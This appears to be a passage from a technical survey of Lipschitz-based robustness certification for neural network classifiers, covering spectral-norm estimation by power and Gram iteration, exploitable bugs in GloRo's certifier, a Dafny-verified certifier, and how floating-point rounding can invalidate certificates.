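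The two bounds use the root-mean-square norm, which divides a vector's $\ell_2$ length by the square root of its number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, multiplying by $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or about 0.057, converts them to $\ell_2$ bounds of about 0.87 and 435. To certify an image at 36/255, the first network would need a margin of 0.17 and the second a margin of 87. Newhouse and colleagues do not report margins or certified accuracy, so the attack results show greater empirical robustness but not how many images could be certified for either network. The networks also differ in optimiser and norm control, and 45% accuracy is far below that of the convolutional networks described earlier.

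The same methods kept the Lipschitz bound finite in transformers, but this required a modified form of attention and weighted averages in place of the usual skip connections. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. A version that matched the 39.4% accuracy of an unconstrained model had a bound of $10^{264}$. Its largest activation on a test batch was only 160, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case the bound allows.

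### Bounds from below and from above

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, and even a small underestimate can produce a false certificate. For the example matrix, whose norm is 1.3416, the second round gave 1.3344. If a network has ten such layers and each is divided by this estimate, every layer has a norm of 1.0055, and the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.056 instead of 1. An image with a margin of 0.205 then appears to have a certified radius of 0.145, which exceeds 36/255 (0.141), but the valid radius is only 0.137.

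*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) makes the same objection to power iteration for convolutions. Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose:

$$G_0 = W, \qquad G_{k+1} = G_k^\top G_k.$$

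Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm $\|G\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm and takes no iteration to compute. Hence

$$\|W\|_2 \le \|G_k\|_F^{1/2^k}$$

at every step. The sum of squares inside the Frobenius norm includes all the singular values, but repeated squaring makes the largest dominate. For the example matrix, the two methods close in on the norm from opposite sides.

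| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0000 | 1.4142 |
| Second | 1.3344 | 1.3458 |
| Third | 1.3415 | 1.3417 |

A Gram step takes more computation than a step of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. This matters less for certification than for training, because the norm of a finished network needs computing only once.

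### The failure in GloRo's code

Software bugs can also invalidate a certificate. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method that adds an "abstain" class.

The most damaging one was in the power iteration. To rescale the vector to length 1 after each round, the code divided it by its length plus $10^{-9}$, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. The added term is not negligible when a layer has very small weights. In a toy network with a single weight of 0.00001, the code estimated the layer's norm as 0.0000094.

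To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling, described above, left the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. But the code increasingly underestimated the norm of the shrinking layer and eventually reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

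The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. When computing the abstain score, it should have excluded only the winning class from the rivals, but it excluded every class tied with the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the image at any radius, even though such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third flaw was that, with weights of about $10^{-38}$, the computed Lipschitz constant was rounded to 0, so the code certified every prediction.

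The first and third of these flaws arise only with unusually small weights, and the second only with tied scores, so they do not imply that published GloRo results are badly wrong. Tobler and colleagues consider the code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for the finished network.

### A certifier with a proof

They wrote one in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program uses exact fractions. It computes the layer norms by Gram iteration, shortening the numbers after each step and adding a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess $r$ for $\sqrt x$ with $(r+x/r)/2$. That average is never below $\sqrt x$, so both approximations can only overestimate the norms, which keeps the certificates sound. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra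 as axioms.

For the last layer, the program computes a separate bound for each pair of classes, as Tsuzuku and colleagues had done. Certifying one prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, mainly because the program uses exact fractions.

On networks trained normally with GloRo, the verified bounds barely lowered certified accuracy. On MNIST, it was 95.40% at a radius of 0.3, 0.01 percentage points below the figure from the unverified code. The certificates were also fairly tight there, since the share of images that withstood several attacks was only 1.72 points above the share with certificates. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, 0.22 points below the unverified figure. Accuracy was this low because the program can handle only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets.

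### Rounding errors

Even this certifier assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding can invalidate certificates from a wide range of implementations. They proposed calculating certificates with interval arithmetic, rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. This accounts for rounding errors in the calculation of the radius, but the network's own rounding needs a separate bound.

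Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because two arbitrarily close inputs can produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding step. Murray found counterexamples to certificates from the verified program on all of the paper's three image networks, even though the slack in a Lipschitz certificate might be expected to absorb such small errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search of the test images found no false certificates at the usual radii.

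An attacker who controls the weights can cause this problem in practice. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output offsets to cancel the addition. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so large rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found a differently classified image within that radius. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

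Murray's remedy adds two error terms to the usual condition. For each rival class $j$, the computed margin $\hat M_j(x)$ must satisfy

$$\hat M_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon.$$

Here $L_j$ bounds how fast the exact margin over class $j$ can change, $E_0$ bounds the rounding error at the image $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at every point within the radius. The margin computed at $x$ may exceed the exact one by up to $E_0$, the exact margin may then fall by up to $L_j\varepsilon$, and rounding at the perturbed image may lower the result by up to $E_\varepsilon$. If the condition holds, the margin computed at the perturbed image is still positive. The method rejects all the false certificates that Murray found.

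The table shows how much this extra safety lowers certified accuracy. The method in the last column runs the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some of the quantities that the basic method replaces with worst-case estimates.

| Dataset and radius | Clean | GloRo's code | Verified, exact arithmetic | With rounding errors | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
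| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.74% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding more than halves the certified accuracy. The estimated rounding error grows with the input's norm, whereas $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius, and a typical CIFAR-10 input here has a norm about 207 times the radius. On average, the two error terms together slightly exceed $L_j\varepsilon$. A network with the same architecture, trained on handwritten characters, lost less than one percentage point of certified accuracy because its inputs had smaller norms and its radius was larger. The CIFAR-10 loss comes from worst-case estimates, so it does not mean that rounding changes that many predictions.

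Murray also cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on its rounding errors. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It covers only fully connected networks whose activations act on each number separately, which excludes convolutional networks and MaxMin.
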